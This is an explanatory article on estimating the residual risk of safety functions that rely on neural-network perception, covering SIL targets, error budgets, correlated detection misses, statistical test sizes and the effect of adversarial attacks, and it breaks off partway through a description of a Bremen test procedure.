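# Residual risk of neural-network safety functions and the part adversarial attacks play in the estimate

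## Safety functions, residual risk and adversarial attacks

A safety function is meant to bring equipment into a safe state or keep it in one. Engineers build such functions into machines, vehicles, trains and aircraft, and they have to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small before the equipment goes into use. They have established methods for showing this for relays, valves and conventional software. These methods work less well when the safety function relies on a neural network for perception, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules, and they work even less well when someone deliberately tries to make the network fail.

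A driverless train might use a forward-facing camera and a neural network that processes each image and reports any person, vehicle or fallen tree on the track. When the network reports an obstacle, a controller applies the emergency brake. Together, the camera, network, controller and brake perform the safety function, and the safe state is a standstill short of the obstacle. A false alarm stops the train unnecessarily, which is mostly a nuisance. A missed obstacle can kill someone, so this is the dangerous failure, and most of the calculation concerns it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a similar example, an aircraft braking system whose camera and network detect No Entry signs at an airport, so that a distracted crew gets a warning before the aircraft taxies into a restricted area.

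### Risk and what remains of it

Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. This is the definition in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Harm covers injury to people and also damage to property or the environment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university compendium, writes the combination as a product, with one line for each hazardous event *i*:

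Riskᵢ = Fᵢ × Cᵢ

F is the frequency of the event and C is the range of consequences it can have. For the train, the event is "obstacle ahead, no braking", and the consequences range from a broken branch to several deaths. The camera and brake lower F but have little effect on C, except when late braking still slows the train somewhat before the collision.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013) distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user adds more, such as fences along the line or a lower speed limit near stations. Security specialists use the term for the portion of risk left after security measures, as defined in *residual risk*, a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A train builder who has counted only equipment faults and a security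 analyst who has counted only break-ins can both report a residual risk, but neither figure is the probability that the train hits someone. For a neural network open to attack, the term has to cover the risk that remains after both safety and security measures.

Residual risk is never zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. A safety target expresses this level as the highest rate or probability of a dangerous event that the system may have. Pai explains that in civil aviation, a failure with only minor effects may occur with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and the permitted probability falls as the effects get worse.

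A risk budget divides the safety target among the causes that can lead to the dangerous event. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives a simple example in which the system may fail on at most one demand in ten. It assigns 0.05 of this 0.1 to hardware failures and 0.05 to the learned algorithm. It then splits the algorithm's share equally between wrong classifications and the chance that training on a limited sample has produced misleading parameters, at 0.025 each, with no separate share for adversarial attacks.

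### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Each level has a band of permitted failure rates.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
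| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A demand is an occasion when the equipment needs the function. The right-hand column applies to functions with less than one demand a year on average, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor. The hourly column applies to functions with at least one demand a year and to those that run continuously as part of normal operation.

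Lundteigen links the two by multiplying the failure probability by the demand rate. A function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ fails once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. The same calculation works for the train, here with invented figures. If an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours of running and the system misses one obstacle in 2,000, the dangerous event has a rate of 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is inside the SIL 2 band. If the same train runs through a town and meets an obstacle every ten hours, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is worse than SIL 1 allows. Tests of a network measure errors per image or per obstacle, and converting these to an hourly rate requires knowing how often obstacles appear.

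A function that fails on more than one demand in ten has no SIL, and Lundteigen treats a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic for a single function. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

### Random and systematic failures

A SIL also prescribes how much care goes into development, because of how IEC 61508 classifies failures. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification*, the standard divides failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures, which include software failures.

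A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded, for example when a solder joint cracks or a relay contact wears out. A manufacturer with thousands of identical parts in service can still count failures and estimate a rate, which goes into the risk calculation.

A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove it. Software bugs cause failures of this kind. They are in the program from the start and, according to a note in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, produce failures when the input data activate them. Engineers do not usually assign bugs a failure rate. Instead, they follow a development process that becomes stricter as the SIL rises and aims to make the effect of systematic faults negligible. Among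 the examples in Lundteigen's compendium, automated checking of error-prone code carries no particular recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but a strong one at SIL 3 and 4, and one manufacturer of safety controllers bans loops in safety programs written in a common text-based language. Pai notes that aviation likewise sets numerical targets for hardware but gives software an assurance level that dictates how rigorous its development must be.

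The distinction between systematic and random failure has never been perfectly clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, found the official definition of random failure incomplete and raised the case of a few stray photons that disturb a bit in memory. For most equipment, such cases do little to weaken the usual approach, in which engineers assign failure rates to parts and follow a disciplined process to develop programs. Together, the failure rates and the process support the claim that the train is safe.

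### Why a trained network fits neither class

Once training has ended and its parameters are fixed, the network is deterministic, meaning that the same image always produces the same output. If the network gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. Pai concludes that the network's errors are systematic, and they meet the standard's definition of systematic errors.

However, rigorous development, the usual remedy for systematic errors, works badly for neural networks because it depends on a specification against which someone can check the code. Nobody has a written specification of what a person on a railway track looks like in every light and posture, so developers use training images instead. The network also has no faulty line of code that a reviewer could find and correct. Even after the most careful development, the network gives a wrong output for some share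 of possible inputs, and the developers do not know which inputs these are or exactly how large the share is.

What they can do is put a probability on meeting one. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. The error rate is the probability that the network's output is wrong on an input drawn from that profile:

error rate = Σₓ wrong(x) × P(x)

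The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability of x in the operational profile, and wrong(x) is 1 if the network errs on x and 0 if it does not. Randomness enters only through P. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model this way. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same sum and equates it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, which connects machine learning to the table of SILs.

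A network's errors can look random even when its response to each input is certain. Suppose the train's network misses obstacles in only one kind of scene, a person in grey clothing with a low sun behind them, and one obstacle in 1,000 appears in such a scene. The error rate is then 0.001. In a log of the train's operation, the misses look as random as the failures of a worn part, because the weather and the habits of pedestrians determine when they happen. If the train moves to an east-west line where one obstacle in 50 appears in such a scene, the error rate rises twentyfold to 0.02, although the network is unchanged.

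Braband and Schäbe conclude that a learned system adds to the *random* dangerous failures and should receive part of the budget for them. They call this a key difference from ordinary software. Pai also models the network's errors as random and uses the model to set requirements for the network. But Pai rules out using it to verify that the finished network meets them, because a formula that treats frames as independent draws does not describe the real system. Successive images from one camera resemble one another, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely.

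Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects the approach more broadly. Khlaaf argues that methods built for random hardware failures do not suit learned systems, because measuring failures as if they were random does not uncover the design flaws behind them. This is plainly right in part, since an engineer cannot learn from an error rate of 0.001 that low sun and grey clothing cause the errors, and would want to fix the problem if they knew. (Khlaaf also calls the behaviour of learned models non-deterministic, but Pai's description is better for a perception network with fixed parameters.) But an operator who has to compare the train with a safety target needs a number, and good process alone does not supply one for this kind of component. A safety case for the train therefore needs both a search for causes and an estimate of the failure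 rate.

Determinism also limits the benefit of backup systems. Doubling relays helps a great deal because two relays seldom wear out at the same moment, but two cameras that feed copies of the same network will both miss the person in grey. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant channels fail at once for the same reason. One countermeasure is a run-time monitor, a component that checks the network during operation and triggers a safe reaction, such as slowing the train, when the network's output should not be trusted.

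### Adversarial examples and attacks

The failures discussed so far were unintentional. An adversarial example is an input that someone or something has altered, often slightly, in a way that makes a network misinterpret it when a person would not. For example, the network in a car might read a stop sign with a few strips of tape on it as a speed limit sign, while a human driver would still recognize it as a stop sign. NIST (2025) lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases in computer vision. In an adversarial attack, someone who wants the network to fail deliberately constructs or places adversarial examples. An attacker targeting the train might fix a printed pattern to an object on the track so that the network no longer reports the object as an obstacle.

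Researchers usually describe an attack as a search for a change Δ to the original image x that makes the network's output on x + Δ wrong while the size of Δ stays below a limit ε. "Size" can mean the largest change to any single pixel or a measure of the change over the whole image. The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the output wrong. A large distance is good for the defender, but it is a length, not a probability, so it cannot go directly into a risk budget. Tasks other than sign recognition are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) surveys attacks on vehicle detection, lane recognition, the prediction of other road users' paths, and perception by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

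Other attacks on perception work at different points in the chain:

- In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, so that the finished network already contains the error.
- In sensor deception, an attacker feeds the sensor a false signal, for instance by dazzling the camera or sending fake laser echoes to a lidar.
- In model poisoning, an attacker alters the network's parameters (its weights), for example at a supplier before delivery.

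Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which keeps hostile surroundings from harming the system. An attack on the train's camera involves both, since the attacker acts on the network and the train then hits a person. Describing such an attack requires two more quantities. Attack frequency is how often someone attempts an attack, per hour, trip or demand. Attack success probability is the probability that an attempt leads to the dangerous event at system level, which here means a collision, not just a wrong label on one image. Security engineers use their own procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), to rate attacks by feasibility and impact.

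### An average and a chosen input

The error rate is an average over natural inputs, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses the input. In the toy case, the network missed only one obstacle in 1,000 because the fatal scene was rare. If an attacker can reproduce that scene, the probability of a miss during an attack is close to 1. The figure of 0.001 remains correct for operation without an attack.

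The formula for adversarial training, a defence that Yan and Yin review, makes the contrast exact. It still averages over natural images, but for each one it takes the worst image within distance ε. Applied to the error rate, this gives two quantities:

- without an attack, the average of wrong(x);
- under attack, the average of the maximum of wrong(x′) over all x′ within ε of x.

The adversarial error rate can never be smaller than the error rate in normal operation, because the unaltered image is itself one of the permitted choices. It can be much larger, because altered images that practically never arise in normal operation have a P(x) near zero and add almost nothing to the normal error rate, however many of them there are. A network could pass a test on a million natural images without an error even if each image had a neighbour within ε on which the network fails.

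Pai proposes a way to restore some of these inputs to the average. Pai argues that failures under small disturbances show that the developers defined the operational profile too narrowly, and that part of the permitted error should be allocated to these failures, although Pai's own worked figures omit this allocation. This is sensible for fog on the lens or a scratched sign, because the frequency of such disturbances can be measured. Whether adversarial examples belong in the calculation when no attacker is present is a separate, disputed question. When an attacker is present, the frequency of adversarial examples depends on what people decide to do.

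The SIL table shows how much that decision matters. If every attack on a train succeeded, staying within SIL 2 (fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour) would require fewer than one attempt per million hours of running, even if the system never failed for any other reason. Testing the network cannot show that attempts are this rare, because their frequency depends on people's behaviour. The probability that an attack succeeds is also less stable than the failure rate of a relay. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, and NIST warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. When that happens, the residual risk rises suddenly for every train in the fleet that carries the same network, even though the trains' hardware, software and routes have not changed.

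## From a system's safety target to an error budget for the network

Safety engineers usually set component requirements from the top down. They start with the dangerous event and draw a fault tree, a diagram that branches from the event down to the failures that can cause it. The probabilities of these failures roughly add up if any one of them is enough to cause the event, and multiply if the failures are independent and must all happen together.

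Suppose that a train may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000, and that a fault in any one of the camera, network, controller or brake is enough to cause a miss. The designers might allow 10⁻⁴ each for the camera, controller and brake, which leaves 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the network. Any split with the same total would meet the target, so it makes sense to give the largest share to the part that is hardest to improve.

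Conventional software usually has no number in such a tree, so giving the network one needs a justification.

### Why the network gets a share

Braband and Schäbe base their justification on the similarity between training a network and fitting a statistical model. Developers fit a network to examples much as a statistician fits a line to points, and the fitted parameters depend on which examples are in the sample. IEC 61508 calls for a predictable system, and a network is predictable only in the statistical sense, so they count its errors among the random failures. The SIL stays the same, since a missed obstacle does the same harm whatever technology is used.

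Their example has two classes of object, "left" and "right", and a single measurement X for each object. X has a normal distribution in each class, with means m_L and m_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The system classifies an object as left if X is at most z, and otherwise as right. If left means "obstacle" and right means "clear track", the dangerous error is to classify a left object as right. Its probability is

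α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If the designers knew m_L and σ_L, they could get α = 0.025 by placing z 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for obstacles.

The system has to estimate the means and standard deviations from training examples. Braband and Schäbe therefore calculate with the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals, meaning larger standard deviations and means that lie closer together. Their printed formulas for the means swap the two bounds, but the text is clear. They also allow a probability γ that a true value lies beyond its bound. This applies once to the mean and once to the standard deviation, so α + 2γ has to fit within the 0.05 allotted to the algorithm in the SIL 1 budget. With α at 0.025, γ is 0.0125.

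In an invented example where the obstacles in the sample have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this method puts z at about 2.1 with 1,000 training examples and at about 3.6 with only 20. A higher z makes the train brake for more stretches of clear track, so a smaller sample leads to more false alarms.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because they assume that the distributions are normal. This assumption matters more as the target gets stricter. The same split at SIL 4 leaves an α of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which puts z about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean even with known parameters, and a sample of ordinary size is too small to show that the normal curve still holds that far out. Nobody has a comparable formula for camera images. The example is good evidence that a risk budget can include a network's errors, but it gives no method for finding the right number for a real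 network.

### The aircraft braking system

Pai goes further and derives a requirement for single images for the network that detects No Entry signs at an airport. The system and most of its fault tree come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai considers only the alert to the crew, not automatic braking. The pilots remain the main protection, so a failure of the alert counts as minor.

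The calculation has five steps:

1. The alert function may malfunction with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Over the assumed four-hour flight, this comes to 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
2. The fault tree gives a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the network component misses. The rest is for other causes, such as hardware failures and faults in the warning system.
3. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this target per taxi operation, though the halving in effect makes it the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
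4. The network processes 12 images of each sign, and the software that follows it confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least six of them, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.
5. Pai looks for a per-image miss probability *p* that keeps the probability of seven or more misses below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The figure of 12 images depends on the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second, the pilot needs three seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and detection has to begin no more than 85 metres from the sign. By a rough calculation, reaction and braking take 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

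If each image is an independent trial, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight to 12 misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, bringing the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. For p = 0.124, the sum is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the target. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and treats 0.124 as the limit for the true value. The gap between them allows for sampling error and helps determine how many test images the developers need.

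A network that overlooks one image in ten can thus satisfy a target of one missed sign in 5,000. It misses 1.2 of 12 images on average, and the system fails only if the network misses nearly six times that many. The permitted miss probability also depends on the confirmation rule, rising to about 0.17 if five detections are enough and falling to about 0.08 if seven are needed. Requiring fewer detections makes false alarms more likely, but Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

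The permitted miss probability also depends on the choice of formula. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead and arrived at a permitted miss probability of 0.19 with confirmation after five detections. For these values, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

### When the misses come together

The lenient per-image figure depends on independent errors, but dirt or glare on a sign can easily last through all 12 images.

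Suppose the network misses one sign in 100 in every image, perhaps because the sign has faded, and randomly misses 9.1% of the images of all other signs. The overall miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system now misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target. Even if the network were perfect on all other signs, the target would allow only one such sign in 5,000.

Real signs probably differ by degrees in how likely they are to be missed. We can model this by giving each sign its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with an average of 0.1. The more these probabilities vary, the higher the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign. All the calculations use Pai's confirmation rule and average miss rate.

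| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | nine tenths |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 40 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

With a correlation of 0.01, most signs have a miss probability between roughly 0.07 and 0.13. Even this small variation uses up almost the whole safety margin, and a developer cannot detect it by testing the network on single, unrelated images.

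The strength of the correlation in real detectors is less clear. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as highly correlated, because they depend on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. They give the example of a distant car that a lidar detector missed for three time steps, probably because of the distance and the car's black surfaces. Before the misses, the tracking software had put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. Treating the three misses as independent, each with a probability of 0.05, lowers this to 11%, whereas allowing for persistent misses lowers it only to 87.5%. The independence assumption can therefore also do harm inside the running system, by making it stop tracking a car that is still there.

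However, when Motro and Ghosh added persistent misses to their tracker, its score on a standard measure of tracking accuracy hardly changed, rising from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Some misses are also isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector misses in one frame but finds in the frames just before and after. A vote over 12 images removes such errors very well. The braking system needs a measurement of the mixture of persistent and isolated misses for its own network and signs, which neither study can supply.

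### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai concedes that the images are not independent and gives two reasons for using the binomial formula anyway. The first is that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements based on random errors are "the tolerable worst-case". This does not follow, because a network that recognises nine out of ten signs in every image of them, and the tenth in none, has a per-image miss probability of 0.1. It meets the per-image requirement but misses 10% of all signs.

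Pai's other reason is that the formula is used only to set the requirements, while the tests use realistic, correlated data. This is a better argument, because the requirements include the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which a network with strongly correlated errors would fail. But the testers then have to demonstrate the strict target directly, on thousands of separate approaches to signs, so the lenient figure of 0.1 no longer reduces the testing they have to do.

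Another item on Pai's list limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 18.7%, or two images out of 12. This limit cannot sensibly apply to every sequence, because a network with independent errors and a miss probability of 0.1 exceeds it in about one sequence in nine. If it did apply to every sequence, it would rule out persistent misses.

Developers could also set a per-image requirement that holds for any pattern of errors. A sign is missed only if at least seven of its images are missed, so the probability of missing a sign cannot exceed 12*p*/7. Keeping this below 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires a *p* of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124. The real requirement lies between these two figures, and determining it requires data on whole sequences.

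The same difficulty affects the theory behind test results. A report by the company Daedalean and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains that guarantees about a model's performance on unseen data assume that the development data and the inputs in operation are both sampled independently. Successive video frames break this assumption.

Pai also assumes that the pre-processing of the video introduces no adversarial changes. This excludes an attacker who has got into the software between the camera and the network, but not someone who puts a sticker on the sign, because the camera would simply record the altered sign. The figure of 0.1 does not allow for such a sticker, which would be there in all 12 images. If the sticker makes the network miss the sign in most of them, the vote gives no protection.

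### A stopped car on the road

Researchers in automated driving have made similar calculations. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, divide a bound on crashes among hazardous situations and work through one of them, a car standing still in the road ahead. For each situation, they multiply three quantities:

crash probability ≤ exposure × probability of a hazardous series of misses × probability that such a series ends in a crash

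Their lidar detector runs at ten frames per second, and the tracker behind it drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they find that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can then be enough to cause a collision. A crash therefore needs at least 14 misses, and an approach from the top speed of 40 km/h lasts up to 55 frames. They cautiously assume that any 14 misses, consecutive or not, cause a crash.

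In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raise these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. With the raised rates, the binomial formula puts the probability of at least 14 misses at 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of that total, although they make up only 3.5% of the data and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the allowance for sampling error is large with only 67 frames, and the formula magnifies it.

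Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres and derive a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 126 hours of driving. The bound would be in the SIL 2 range only if it were an hourly rate. The true rate should be lower than the bound, since several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but the calculation falls far short of showing that the detector is good enough for even SIL 1.

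The independence assumption, by contrast, can make the estimate too low. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but say that, with an unusual car, one miss probably means the detector will miss every later frame too. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the probability of a hazardous series of misses would be at least 10⁻³, ten times their figure. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. They also point out that whether misses are independent depends on their cause. Rain may disturb each frame independently, whereas a car's poorly reflecting surface stays the same throughout the approach.

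*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same limits of nine and five misses for a camera-based detector, and treats a miss as hazardous only if the missed car is inside a defined region of interest. Leaving out harmless errors can change the budget considerably. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated false and missed detections in two large driving datasets by measures such as how hard the car would have to brake or swerve. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They warn that such ratings help to find dangerous errors but cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

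Short gaps in detection can be serious. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes motorway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The cars collided in 27.3% of these runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. The same number of misses scattered over a longer drive would probably have done little harm, so a budget that counts only the average number of misses omits the most important factor, which is whether they occur in succession.

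Perception is also only one branch of the tree. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models road junctions and finds that the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, has by far the largest influence on safety. This is largely because the model assigns perception failures a low probability. The result supports giving the driving policy a large share of the error budget only if the developers have already shown that hazardous perception failures are rare.

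### Targets for driverless trains

Rail experts have not yet agreed on the target from which such a calculation would start. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that analyses of the safety objectives partly contradict one another. European rules allow three ways of setting an acceptable risk: following an established code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the system with an existing one.

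No general code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning. Explicit estimates have led to requirements ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, depending on the function. The German research project safe.trAIn settled on a failure probability of 1% per demand. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in a protected environment, so the remaining benchmark is the human driver. A simple estimate of 10⁻³ driver errors per hour leads to fairly demanding targets for a camera system. But one study found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they can rarely see an obstacle and react in time. A much weaker system might be acceptable by that standard.

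Even with the target fixed at 1%, the network's allowable miss rate depends strongly on how correlated its errors are. If a train used the aircraft's rule of six detections in 12 images, and the network's errors were independent, the network could miss an obstacle in about 23% of images and still meet the target. To guarantee the target for any pattern of errors, the network would have to miss the obstacle in no more than about 0.6% of images.

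## Estimating the error rate by statistical testing

Once a network has a share of the risk budget, its developers must show that it stays within that share. The most direct way is to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, run the network on them and count the errors. If the network misses k out of N obstacles, k/N estimates its error rate, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. Safety engineers therefore use an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.

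### Bounds from a count of errors

The calculation is simplest when the test produces no errors. A network with error rate p gets N independent inputs right with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a network passes n independent tests without an error, its error rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n. The table gives the number of error-free tests a developer needs to show that a network stays within the highest failure probability allowed at each SIL.

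| SIL | Failure probability per demand | Error-free tests, 95% confidence | Error-free tests, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 66 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 688 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Each test here is a whole demand, such as one obstacle on the track, and not a single image.

The bound rises with each error observed but remains usable. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/N after one error, 6.3/N after two and 17/N after ten. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) uses the same binomial reasoning and suggests a threshold of 0.1%, which corresponds to the last column of the table.

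The error-free test is short, but a good network can fail it. If the true error rate is half the permitted rate p, the network gets through 3/p inputs without an error only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a network of this quality and limits the risk of rejecting it as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. To give such a network a 90% chance of passing while keeping 95% confidence, the test needs about 25.5/p inputs and allows up to 17 errors. For a target of 1% per demand, that means about 2,550 obstacles, compared with 299 for the error-free test.

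If the chance that the bound is wrong also counts toward the target, as in Braband and Schäbe's example, 95% confidence is far too low for a target of 10⁻⁴, because the remaining 5% is 500 times the target. Splitting the target equally between the error rate and the chance of a wrong bound requires nearly 200,000 error-free tests instead of 30,000. This is very pessimistic, because it assumes that a network which passes the tests despite exceeding the permitted error rate always fails, when it is probably only somewhat worse than permitted.

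### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai calculates the sample size for the airport sign detector with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ δ = 2e^(−2Nε²), so N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 10⁻³ and ε to 0.012, half the gap between the 10% miss rate allowed in the test and the true limit of 12.4%. This gives 7.601/0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images.

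An exact binomial calculation requires far fewer test images than Hoeffding's inequality. If the network misses 10% of the test images, about 7,400 images are enough for the same tolerance and confidence, or about 6,500 if only a true error rate above the estimate matters. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where counts fluctuate most. Pai calls the Hoeffding figure a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation to the binomial distribution as an alternative.

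Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for strict targets. Using it to measure an error rate near 2 × 10⁻⁴ to within 10⁻⁴ would take 380 million samples at 99.9% confidence (δ = 10⁻³). Showing only that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, at the same confidence, takes about 34,500 tests if none of them produces an error.

In this form, the inequality applies only to images not used in training, because a network fits its training images better than new ones. Statistical learning theory provides bounds based on the training data instead, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's guidance notes that these are often too loose for large networks unless developers have unreasonable amounts of data. The safety nets of the title avoid sampling by checking the network on every possible input. This works for a controller with a few inputs that each take only a few values, but not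 for images, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of even 28 × 28 pixels.

### What counts as one test

All these formulas require independent inputs, but successive images of the same sign are not independent. If the 26,393 images came in sequences of 12, they would show about 2,200 signs. With a correlation of 0.1 between misses in the same sequence, the images would be equivalent to about 12,600 independent ones. If every miss lasted for the whole sequence, they would be equivalent to about 2,200.

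Testers can avoid the problem by counting whole approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the aircraft meets its target of one missed sign in 5,000, they need about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) does something similar for robot navigation by sampling whole environments. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a robot in a new environment from the same distribution never mistakes space occupied by obstacles for free space during its run. The guarantee holds however correlated the images within a run are, but the developers have to collect many environments.

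### The Bremen test

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen propose a test that examines the network's internals. They develop it for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. Their train has several redundant detection channels, so they can accept a network that misses 4% of obstacles. They want to estimate this rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence.

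They first calculate what an ordinary test would need, using the bound

p̂ + 1/(2N) + 3.09 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

where p̂ is the measured miss rate. The result is 367,702 images of obstacles. But Peleska and colleagues distrust such a test, because people choose the images by human categories and the network may group them quite differently. A thousand pictures of different cars might all exercise the same part of the network. They describe this as a lack of independence, which is not quite right, since independence depends on how testers draw the images and not on how the network processes them. Their worry about coverage is still reasonable, because nobody can draw railway obstacles at random from the real operational profile.

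The proposed test has five steps:

1. The developers write the network as a chain of mathematical functions, one for each layer. From this they derive, for each possible answer, a function that equals zero exactly on the images that receive that answer.
2. They sort the training and validation images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines through the space of all images connects them and the network's answer stays the same along the whole chain. Correct and wrong answers go into separate classes, so missed obstacles have classes of their own.
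3. They test new images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once. If an image fits no known class, it starts a new one, and the developers extend the test.
4. They count the missed obstacles in each of the w batches. If the share of misses has mean m and standard deviation s across the batches, the upper confidence bound is m + t × s/√w, where t comes from Student's t-distribution.
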